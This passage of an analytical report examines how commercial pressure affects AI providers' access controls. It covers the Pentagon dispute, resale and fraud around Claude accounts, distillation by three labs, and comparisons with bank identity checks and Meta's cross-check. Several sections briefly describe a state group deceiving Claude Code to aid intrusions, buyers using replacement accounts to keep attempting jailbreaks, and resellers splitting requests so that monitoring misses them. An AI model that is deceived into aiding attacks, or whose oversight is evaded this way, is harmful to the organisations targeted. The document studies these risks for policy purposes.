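Anthropic may also have benefited from the dispute. Government lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen during the case, though Lin thought this reflected the protection of her injunction. Investors also had many other reasons to value a leading AI company highly. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic, filed by employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities. Such support could help Anthropic recruit. The company also kept some government work, with the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly starting to use its Mythos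 model in April.

An ordinary large customer can threaten to withdraw its own spending, but a government can also threaten the revenue a company earns from everybody else. The financial pressure on Anthropic to grant an exemption was therefore many times greater than the value of the contract. Anthropic kept the two bans anyway, which is better evidence than a written promise that it refuses some uses regardless of the money at stake. But it had already agreed to give up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and the department's size probably helped it win those concessions.

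### How quickly competitors filled the gap

By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration. In early October, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reported, citing the BBC, that the department had stopped using Claude. The department had planned to finish the migration by the end of August, but Claude was built into many systems, including Maven, a data platform that the contractor Palantir runs for the military.

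Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar had an interest in reassuring a major customer. Still, the Pentagon replaced one of its main AI suppliers in a little over seven months, so Anthropic's refusal probably delayed rather than prevented any use that the other companies allow.

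The models that replaced Claude may not be any safer. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If Amodei was right that such models are too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, that presumably applies to the replacements as well. A limit on military use would have to cover all suppliers to be effective, and only a law or an agreement among the companies could achieve that. Hegseth's memorandum instead makes the permissive clause a condition of sale for every supplier.

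The rulings may also leave the public knowing less about which restrictions government customers have had removed. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. Anthropic's two bans became widely known because the company argued for them in public, and Lin found that the government had punished it for doing so. The next supplier with similar doubts has good reason to negotiate privately or give way early.

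## Resold and fraudulent AI accounts

Some customers avoid an AI provider's conditions of access by using someone else's account. Some sellers offer stolen logins, while others open accounts under false pretences and pass on their customers' requests. Either way, the provider answers people it never checked or has decided not to serve.

Resale can be legitimate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude with Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to people who reach Claude through cloud platforms and authorised resellers. The problems come from sellers who lack that permission.

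### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes how three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, for what it calls national security reasons, so the laboratories went through proxy services that resell access. They then used distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often legitimately distill their own models.

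| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, the grading of answers, censorship-safe versions of sensitive political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

The roughly 16.5 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which showed variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times through hundreds of them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests, which made the copying harder to spot.

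Anthropic says it identified each laboratory with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't easily check this, since most of the evidence is in Anthropic's own logs. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the company had not announced any lawsuits. Many commentators were unsympathetic because Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright claim by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded. Their complaint about consistency is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the accounts existed.

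Anthropic also argued that copied models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the claim is partly right, because the classifiers stay with the provider and a laboratory can copy Claude's coding skill without copying its refusals. But a laboratory can't learn from answers that Claude declined to give, so the risk is greatest for skills that Claude shares freely but that can also be used for harm, such as programming.

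### Who sells and who buys

By autumn 2026, resale had become an ordinary business in parts of China. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other American models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) reports that sellers advertise openly and take payment in yuan.

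Nobody seems to have measured the whole market. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) mentions tens of thousands of resellers nationwide. The number is best treated as a rumour, because the article is an Indian news agency's summary of a South Korean newspaper's report, which drew partly on The Information. The same article reports that buyers include scholars and engineers who prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Most of them presumably want nothing that Claude would refuse a programmer in a country where it is available.

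Criminals also buy access to AI models. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a September *Financial Times* report, says Google's threat intelligence analysts found sellers on criminal marketplaces offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. A 97% discount would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. A seller would struggle to make money at that price unless someone else was paying the bill or many buyers were sharing one account. The analysts did find stolen logins for sale.

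John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, worries that attackers who buy cheap access can run expensive models for a fraction of what their victims pay to defend themselves with the same models.

### How the $2.3 billion estimate was made

Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic had earned this money before it restricted or closed the accounts. It disclosed the estimate in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public.

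Two weeks later, the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti converted the percentage into dollars in *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* ("Buyers of grey access to Claude brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion", 2026). The news site Lenta.ru explains that Vedomosti took 5% and 7% of Anthropic's $33.24 billion revenue for the nine months, which gives $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion.

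The multiplication is correct, but the headline attributes all the money to grey-market buyers. Anthropic's category included every customer the company had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). A programmer in Moscow with a resold account would count, and so would a fraudster who used Claude to write scam messages from an account in their own name. Anthropic did not identify the customers, so the share that came from resale is unknown. The total could also be too low, because it leaves out violations the company has not found.

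An estimate cited by Lenta.ru provides a rough check. It puts grey-market access to foreign AI models through Chinese proxies at 100 to 150 million roubles a month, which was under $2 million at November's exchange rates. If that describes the Russian market, as it appears to, nine months would come to about $16 million at most, less than 1% of even the lower estimate for Anthropic. Buyers don't pay resellers the same amount that resellers pay Anthropic, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that difference, so Russian buyers of this kind can't have contributed much of the money.

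Ordinary subscribers probably didn't contribute most of the revenue from rule-breaking accounts either. 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's reading of the filing, puts subscriptions at about 20% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If the rule-breakers had all been subscribers, their payments would have made up roughly 25% to 35% of subscription income, which seems implausibly high. Much of the money must have come from accounts that pay by volume, which could include large proxy networks and businesses that broke their contracts.

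### Whether weak checks pay

Anthropic gained revenue from customers it later restricted, but how much profit it made from them is unclear because every answer uses computing power. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It buys extra capacity at higher prices when demand exceeds what it has arranged in advance, and serving customers who broke its rules may have forced it to buy some. Shared subscriptions are especially bad for profit, since a group will use far more of a flat-price account than one person would.

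However, revenue matters more than usual just before a company sells shares. Press reports cited by 极客公园 put Anthropic's possible valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If investors valued all its revenue equally, 5% to 7% of revenue would account for $75 billion to $140 billion of that valuation. This gave the company a strong reason to close accounts slowly until the sale was over.

Anthropic expanded its systems for finding violations and restricting accounts in August and September, before it filed the document, and warned investors that the effort could slow its growth. Experts cited by Lenta.ru thought the crackdown was probably part of the preparations for the listing. That is plausible, because a company that hid such a problem from its new shareholders would face lawsuits when it came out. If the experts are right, securities law had some of the effect of a safety rule. The timing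 also raises the question of why Anthropic had not expanded the systems earlier, when the same customers were already bringing in money.

Resale can also cost the provider money, because a customer whose login is stolen gets the bill for the thief's use and may refuse to pay for computing already supplied. Hultquist points out that many companies are still working out how much AI they need, so a sudden jump in use may not look suspicious to them.

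Copying could cost much more. Even if Anthropic had earned an average of $1 for each of the 16 million exchanges in the February case, that would have been about 0.05% of its revenue for the nine months. A rival that copied Claude's coding skill could take away far more business.

*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the China-related risks in the filing. Anthropic disclosed that its measures for complying with export controls had not always worked, that it had voluntarily reported some failures to comply, and that outsiders had circumvented its controls. It warned that failing to keep foreign states from misusing its models could lead to regulatory action and lost business. In June, export controls imposed over a jailbreak had already kept its two best models offline for nearly three weeks. At the third quarter's rate of about $184 million a day, an order stopping all of Anthropic's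 sales would cost as much as the upper estimate in 13 days.

Weak checks look profitable over a few months but risky over several years. A company that needs money quickly, or doubts that a regulator will act, could still decide they are worth the risk.

### Why resale defeats an identity check

If a security specialist passes an identity check, is given an account with fewer refusals and then sells access to it, every buyer gets the specialist's permissions. The provider's records will show the specialist's real name, even though the buyers wrote the requests.

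Resold accounts also weaken monitoring, because a provider can spot a project split into innocent-looking questions only if it can link those questions to one person. A reseller may spread one buyer's requests across several accounts and send several buyers' requests through the same account. A dangerous series of questions could then look like unrelated questions from different people, and an honest user may be blamed for what someone else on the account asked.

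Even a small amount of resale can make customer verification much less effective. In the earlier worked example, only 0.01% of verified customers' requests were malicious, so a million requests contained 100 malicious ones. If 2% of those requests instead came from people who had bought access from a verified customer, and 1% of the buyers' requests were malicious, the total would rise to 298. Removing the classifier for verified accounts would then be justified only if the average malicious request did less than about $350 of harm, down from about $1,050.

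The 1% rate is invented, and most buyers in China may be no more dangerous than anyone else. But people who could not pass the check themselves have the most reason to buy an account that has passed it. If resellers sold access with reduced refusals, malicious buyers would probably be overrepresented among their customers.

### Ordinary access or reduced refusals?

The published evidence concerns ordinary access. Anthropic did not report that any of the 24,000 accounts had reduced refusals, and the three laboratories wanted Claude's coding and reasoning abilities, which are available to every user. The Google analysts compared black-market prices with those of the most expensive standard subscriptions. No published report on the resale trade mentions a seller offering one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity models.

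Anthropic has provided the closest thing to evidence that resellers have obtained accounts meant for vetted specialists. After the February case, it strengthened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and "security research programs", which it described as the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did not explain what the security researchers' accounts could do. Fraudsters may have wanted them for free credits or because the checks were lighter, and the company did not launch its Cyber Verification Program until two months later.

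IANS reports that some resellers have signed business agreements with Anthropic or Amazon. A business contract does not reduce refusals by itself, but some exemptions require one. A provider that treats a contract as a sign of trustworthiness could end up trusting a reseller's customers too.

The lack of reports does not prove that nobody sells unlocked accounts. Sellers would have good reason to work privately, since a public advertisement would help the provider find the account. Newer requirements for approved security teams, such as physical security keys and lists of permitted networks, should make their accounts harder to share. OpenAI and Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing how many accounts with reduced refusals they have closed because they were resold.

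Attackers may not need an unlock. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. This is roughly what one would expect if attackers had ordinary models at low prices. The reported use of open models also suggests that some attackers would switch to them if resale ended.

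Anthropic's filing describes an earlier case that supports the same conclusion. According to the filing, a Chinese state-backed group manipulated Claude Code in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded with a few. Zhou notes that the attribution is Anthropic's own. By Anthropic's account, the group got the model's help by deceiving it, not by obtaining an exemption.

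Reselling ordinary accounts seems to leave refusals in place but weaken the penalty for trying to get around them. Some black-market sellers promise a free replacement login if the provider bans the first one. A buyer with that guarantee can keep trying jailbreaks with little to lose, while a customer using a real name and a work account could lose access to the tool and perhaps a job.

### Bans and the people they catch

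Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, for violations of every kind, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The number is hard to interpret because it may count the same resellers many times if they replace each closed account with another. Anthropic told investors that offenders might return through replacement accounts.

In October 2026 many Russian users found their Claude accounts restricted, and the business of finding replacements grew. 极客公园 reports that users in mainland China regard Claude as perhaps the AI product that bans people most often. These users were breaking Anthropic's regional rules, so the restrictions were not errors. But the rules exclude people because of where they live, regardless of what they ask. A student in China who wants help with a statistics assignment loses access, as does a laboratory that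 wants to copy the model.

Buyers also take risks that direct customers don't. Their prompts pass through the reseller, which could read them or quietly answer with a cheaper model. If it does, buyers can't complain to Anthropic, since they weren't supposed to have access.

Resale and fraud also harm customers who follow the rules, though in smaller ways. Students, start-ups and security researchers face stricter checks because fraudsters have posed as them. A company whose login is stolen may receive a large bill or lose its account because of what the thief did. Anthropic reports how many bans it overturns on appeal, but that count leaves out honest users who were banned and never appealed. A tougher policy on resale could therefore produce more false accusations than the count suggests.

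### Proposals to identify customers by law

If only one provider tightens its checks, it may lose customers to rivals. A law requiring all providers to do so would remove most of that disadvantage.

The best-known American proposal came from the Commerce Department in January 2024. It would have required US companies that rent out computing power to verify their foreign customers' identities, to ensure that foreign resellers of their services did the same, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump had signed in 2021, but by mid-2025 the department had not finalised those either. According to Zhou, Anthropic was still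 listing compulsory access controls in October 2026 among the measures that future US rules might include.

The proposal would have missed much of the current resale trade even if the department had finished it, because it concerned rented machines on which customers can run software they choose. It could have helped identify a foreign laboratory that trained a model on American computers, but probably not a person who sends questions to Claude through somebody else's account. The proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which also concerns rented computing power, has the same gap.

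A law aimed at resale would need to cover both AI developers and cloud companies. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to 极客公园. If only one group had to check identities, a reseller could go to the other, for example by choosing the cloud company with the weakest checks.

Verifying a customer when the account opens does little if the account is resold the next day. To catch resale, a provider has to keep comparing how the account is used with what its owner said it was for, which means keeping records. This conflicts with zero data retention, and with the privacy of customers who have good reasons not to link their names to their questions.

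Governments could also go after the sellers, and Feldman and co-authors argue that the US government already has the tools to do so. This would spare honest customers another identity check, but American authorities have little power over a business in Beijing. They could more easily reach the accounts that resellers hold in other countries, though they would need providers to find and report those accounts, including the lucrative ones.

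## What bank identity checks show when compliance costs sales

For decades, banks have had to check their customers' identities. The checks bring in no revenue and sometimes turn business away, so a bank has much the same reason to neglect them as an AI company has to loosen a refusal. Researchers and prosecutors have examined banks far more closely than anyone has yet examined AI companies. Their evidence suggests that commercial pressure weakens the checks in large part by limiting what banks spend on compliance, while offers of money from individual customers have had a less consistent effect.

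### How a bank checks its customers

Criminals who earn large sums need to move the money through banks without revealing its source, which is called money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body founded in 1989, sets the global rules against it, which national laws make binding. In the United States, the main law is the Bank Secrecy Act.

When someone opens an account, an American bank must collect their name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and verify their identity. If the customer is a company, FATF's rules also require the bank to identify the beneficial owner, the real person who controls it. The bank then finds out what the customer does and what activity to expect. A large cash deposit every evening is normal for a restaurant but odd for a consultancy. Banks are supposed to scrutinize riskier customers more closely.

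After that, the bank monitors transactions with software that raises an alert when one matches a preset rule, called a scenario. An analyst reviews the alert and, if the activity still looks suspicious, the bank reports it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. The bank must also report every cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days, naming the person who carried it out as well as the account holder.

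The law requires a bank to have written policies, a responsible officer, staff training, independent audits and ongoing checks on customers. Government examiners inspect the results. A bank that wilfully fails to maintain this programme, or knowingly files inaccurate cash reports, commits a crime.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account. If nobody knows who owns it, police who trace dirty money to the company cannot trace it any further. Specialist firms set up shell companies for customers, often for a few hundred dollars, and FATF's rules rely on these firms to collect proof of the owner's identity.

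Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether they do in *Global Shell Games*. The researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, mentioned taxes, liability and confidentiality, and in most versions asked what identity documents the firm needed. The researchers randomly assigned the versions of the email, so any consistent difference in the replies had to come from the wording.

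In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. Other versions suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the rules or penalties, or had the consultant offer to "pay a premium" for confidentiality. Across all versions, 48% of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none.

The table gives the main results outside the separate American experiment, as percentages of all emails sent.

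| Version of the email | No ID required | Uncertified ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Offer to pay extra | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Mention of penalties | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

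The offer of extra money reduced demands for certified ID from 18.9% to 14.2%, a statistically significant drop. Findley and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of firms "can be bribed to flout international rules", but their figures support a weaker conclusion. If firms had been selling anonymity for extra money, more of them should have offered a company without requiring ID. Fewer did, though that difference could be due to chance. Most of the change was an increase in firms that did not reply, some of which may have found the offer suspicious because FATF's guidance warns about customers who offer to pay extra.

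Among firms willing to sell a company, 43% asked the baseline customer for certified ID, and 38% asked the customer offering a premium for it. The share asking for no ID fell from 20% to 16%, while the share accepting an uncertified copy rose. The premium may have led some firms to make slightly laxer checks, but it did not reliably exempt the customer from them.

A few firms did put a price on anonymity. One told a customer with the terrorism profile that it could form the company anonymously "for an extra $25". An American firm sent the same sort of customer an abusive refusal, then added that it would not consider the work for less than $5,000 a month. The first offer was a paid unlock, and the second reply suggests that some refusals are open to negotiation over price.

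Threats of enforcement worked only when firms took the enforcer seriously. Mentioning FATF's rules made almost no difference. In the American experiment, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, cut the share of firms that offered to set up a company without ID from 11.1% to 7.6%. The share demanding certified ID stayed at about 0.4%, while the share that did not reply rose from 73% to 80%, so the firms seem to have protected themselves by avoiding the customer rather than by checking ID.

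Firms in tax havens complied best, despite tax havens having the worst reputations. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get an offer of an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 8 in rich ones. Rich countries had put heavy pressure on tax havens to tighten their rules, and some had neglected their own. Since firms in poor countries complied more often than those in rich ones, the cost of checking a passport was probably not the main obstacle.

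The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020–21 with about 5,400 emails. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that 10% of approaches produced an offer without ID, up from 8.7% a decade earlier, while demands for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Compliance had not visibly improved after a decade of new rules. The researchers call the comparison tentative because the two lists of firms differed, and it covers overall rates, not the effect of a premium.

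One of those new rules created public registers in which companies declare their owners. Nobody verified the entries, and the British register came to list a "Mr XXXXXX" and a "Jesus Christ" resident in "Heaven". AI companies that ask customers to declare that their purpose is lawful have a similar problem if nobody checks the answers.

### Five thousand banks and a richer customer

Firms that sell shell companies are often small and lightly regulated, so Findley, Nielson and Sharman also tested banks. For *Banking bad?* (2024), they formed a dozen real companies in different countries and asked for corporate accounts. They sent over 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks, varying the company's apparent risk and the size of its business.

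The emails mentioned recent business worth more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, according to an early version of the study (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2021, *Behavioral Institutionalism*). This sixty-fold difference had no significant effect on whether banks replied, refused or asked for proper identification, although a bank would expect higher fees from the largest customer.

Banks did not pay much attention to risk either. The strongest warning signs, such as a demand for secrecy or a link to Pakistan, made banks somewhat more likely to refuse or ignore the customer, but did not make them check more carefully. Findley and colleagues suggest that staff follow organisational scripts, standard procedures that leave little room for judgement about risk or reward.

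This result is mildly reassuring, because a script that ignores a customer's wealth also protects against favouritism. But an email from a stranger is a weak test of what a valuable customer can get. Only about 23% of the approaches received a reply, and a claim of $30 million in turnover is less persuasive than a long-standing account worth that much. The experiment also tested only the start of the relationship. Banks have to monitor customers for years afterwards, and TD Bank skimped on that monitoring.

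### How TD Bank stopped looking

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, file inaccurate cash reports and neglect its anti-money-laundering programme. The charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024) cover January 2014 to October 2023.

TD's senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat each year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 the executive in charge of that work wrote about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the US budget for it stayed roughly the same.

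Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's automated system did not monitor 92% of transactions. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth over $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. The system did not check most cheques, transfers between TD accounts, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, a network that American employers commonly use to pay wages.

TD began limiting what it monitored in 2008 and had excluded most of these payments by about 2011, before the period in which prosecutors describe the flat budget policy. The policy therefore did not create this gap, but it helps explain why the gap lasted. Staff proposed monitoring the clearing-house payments after a risk assessment in 2012, and an executive rejected the idea. Employees raised the problem again in 2019 and 2020, without success.

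Cost affected other safeguards more directly. In 2015 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), TD's main federal examiner, told the bank to monitor high-risk customers more closely. TD began designing new monitoring scenarios, paused the project in 2016 for lack of resources, revived it, and paused it again in 2017 partly because of "cost". TD told the examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing the scenarios, but it never introduced them.

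A bank also pays for every alert, because an analyst has to review it. TD added no scenarios between 2014 and late 2022 but removed at least nine. When managers adjusted the monitoring of high-risk countries, they approved only changes that would not increase false positives.

A bank can have good reasons to loosen its monitoring. A consultant told TD in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff could not focus on the riskiest customers. But the bank then needs to find out what now gets through. TD's test for this had staff examine transactions just below a scenario's threshold to see whether the bank should have reported any of them. From 2018 to 2022, TD ran the test on only one of about 40 scenarios.

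TD added payments made through Zelle, a mobile payment service, to two monitoring scenarios designed for much larger wire transfers. One threshold was $10,000 of deposits in five days, although TD's personal customers could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days. Prosecutors concluded that the activity these scenarios were meant to detect effectively could not occur. TD nevertheless told the OCC that it was monitoring Zelle.

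Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD. Da Ying Sze, who ran the largest, had tried many banks and found TD by far the most permissive. On one day in July 2020, he handled $372,000 in cash at one New York branch and $290,000 at another, using accounts in other people's names. He laundered about $474 million through the bank and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, or roughly 12 cents for every $1,000 laundered.

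Small bribes were enough to weaken checks at the branches, but they would have been much less effective if the bank's software had been raising proper alerts. TD had switched off several of the software's alert rules for large business cash deposits in 2011, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off until late 2022.

### The bill, and what happened next

TD forfeited about $452 million and paid a criminal fine of about $1.43 billion, according to Our Today. Penalties from other agencies brought the total to about $3.09 billion, and the bank accepted five years of probation and several years of outside monitoring, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024). White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ’s First Money Laundering Plea* reports that the settlement also capped TD's assets and limited its expansion.

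The bank has since spent heavily on the US programme it had neglected. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) puts the cost of repairing it at $561 million this year and an expected $350 million to $400 million next year. TD plans to complete its own repairs in 2027.

Spread over the period in the charges, the penalties and this year's repairs come to about $370 million a year. TD would have had to save more than that each year to come out ahead, which seems unlikely for the compliance budget of its US division alone. But when executives made the decision in 2016, they knew only that regulators had fined TD $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report about $900 million of suspicious activity on time, not that the later penalties would be more than 80 times as large.

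The growth limits may have hurt TD more than the fines, because they threatened future sales. Place (2026), in *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches*, reported that TD's US profits were growing rapidly despite the limits and that the bank planned 100 new branches, which still need regulators' approval.

Courts have also punished individual employees. *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* (Ni, 2026) reports prison sentences for two mid-level employees who helped move nearly half a billion dollars. *Former Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals* (Appel, 2026) describes another former employee, who admitted laundering about $4.8 million in return for small bribes. These people broke the law for modest sums, but the pressure to keep the budget flat came from people far more senior.

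Other banks have faced cases like TD's. Regulators accused American Express of failing to properly detect and report $13 billion of potentially illicit activity over roughly a decade, and the company was fined $350 million, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. Bank of America agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement over its own anti-money-laundering failures. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* concludes that automated monitoring needs proper oversight and investigators with real authority.

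### What the rules cost and recover

Despite this effort, the authorities recover very little criminal money. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *Does crime still pay?* (2016) that European authorities confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) estimated that anti-money laundering policy has less than a 0.1% effect on criminal finances worldwide, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

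These estimates are rough because nobody knows how much criminals earn. They also leave out crimes that the checks deter and convictions that bank records make possible, so a low recovery rate does not prove that the rules are useless. But FATF's own executive secretary, David Lewis, said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate" because staff were ticking boxes without considering the real risks.

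Sze's search for a permissive bank suggests another reason for the poor results. Stricter banks may have kept his money out, but he needed only one lax bank.

### Honest customers who lose their accounts

Banks can also comply by dropping customers who would be expensive to check, which bankers call de-risking. Suppose a small money-transfer shop earns a bank $400 a year in fees and a thorough review costs $1,000. The bank loses money if it reviews the shop and risks a penalty if it doesn't, so it closes the account even if the owner is honest.

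The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border for *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), a report on de-risking. It estimated that 80% had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers drew closer regulatory oversight. Some of them may have been criminals, but the category also includes ordinary businesses that handle a lot of cash or trade across the border.

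In the experiment with 5,000 banks, the same researcher owned the companies behind all the requests, whether they came from New Zealand or Pakistan. A bank that turned away the Pakistani company because of its country rejected an honest professor whom it might have accepted if the company had been from somewhere else. In AI terms, this was a false refusal, which the bank could have avoided by looking more closely at the owner.

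AI verification programmes could exclude people in the same way, and Microsoft's one-word rejection of "Unmanaged" startups looks a lot like de-risking. Heavier penalties for mistakes could make this worse unless providers are also required or subsidised to review small applicants.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Banks work under specific laws, and examiners can demand their records, while an AI provider mostly sets its own rules. If a provider quietly cut the staff who vet security teams, it might break its published promises, but no equivalent of the Bank Secrecy Act would make that a crime. Proposals to make AI or computing companies identify their customers have made slow progress. TD Bank left most of its transactions unmonitored despite its legal duties, regular examinations and an earlier fine, so a voluntary promise by an AI company is not much assurance by itself.

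Voluntary rules may have the advantage that engineers who wrote a safeguard because they feared a particular danger take more care over whether it works. FATF officials complain that banks, by contrast, carry out checks perfunctorily because a supervisor requires them. But a company still has to fund its engineers' safety work, and xAI's safety team of two or three people suggests that companies don't always fund it adequately.

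Neglect is much easier to prove at a bank than at an AI provider, because banks keep the amount, date and two accounts of each payment for years. These records let prosecutors calculate that TD had missed 92% of its transactions. Nobody could reconstruct what an AI provider had missed among customers with zero data retention, but the provider could record how many requests its classifiers checked, how many alerts they raised and how many of those alerts a person reviewed, without keeping any of the text.

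It is less clear whether banks or AI providers can judge intent better. A large cash deposit into somebody else's account, such as $372,000, is suspicious whatever the depositor says, whereas a security tester and a thief can send an AI model identical requests. But a payment rarely reveals its purpose, while a long conversation with a chatbot may reveal a great deal about the user's. The AI provider can also act earlier, because a refusal may prevent an attack, while laundering usually follows the crime that produced the money. Its mistakes are harder to undo, since it cannot take back an answer, whereas a bank can sometimes freeze the money.

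Small detectors can screen all of a model's traffic cheaply, so an AI company has less excuse than TD for leaving most of it unchecked. Human review remains expensive, and a flat budget would do the most harm there as usage grows. An AI company could show that it was avoiding TD's mistake by publishing its review spending alongside its traffic growth and regularly testing requests that fall just below its classifiers' thresholds.

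Outsiders could also use the bank researchers' method by setting up several security firms with similar qualifications but different budgets, applying to the same verification programme, and comparing the decisions. The firms would have to be genuine, as the companies in the bank study were, because false statements on an application could break the provider's terms or the law. A few dozen applications would detect only a large bias towards big spenders, but the results would still be better evidence than any AI company has published about its own approvals.

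## Social platforms that earn from accounts they police

TD Bank neglected its checks mainly to save money. Social media companies have a more direct conflict of interest, because they lose revenue when they remove a large advertiser or a popular account. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gave some valuable accounts extra review before it enforced its rules on them, and charged many suspected scammers higher prices instead of banning them. X sold a badge that had once shown that the company had checked who ran an account.

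### Extra review for listed accounts

When Meta decides that an ordinary post breaks its rules, it usually removes the post at once. Under a system called cross-check, a post from a listed account stayed up while it went through as many as four further reviews, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022. If any reviewer found that the post complied with the rules, the process ended and the post stayed up. The Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, investigated cross-check after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked documents about it to *The Wall Street Journal*.

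Meta had a good reason to double-check some decisions. It made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, Clegg gave the examples of journalists in conflict zones and activists who draw attention to violence. Software can easily mistake their posts for the material they report on.

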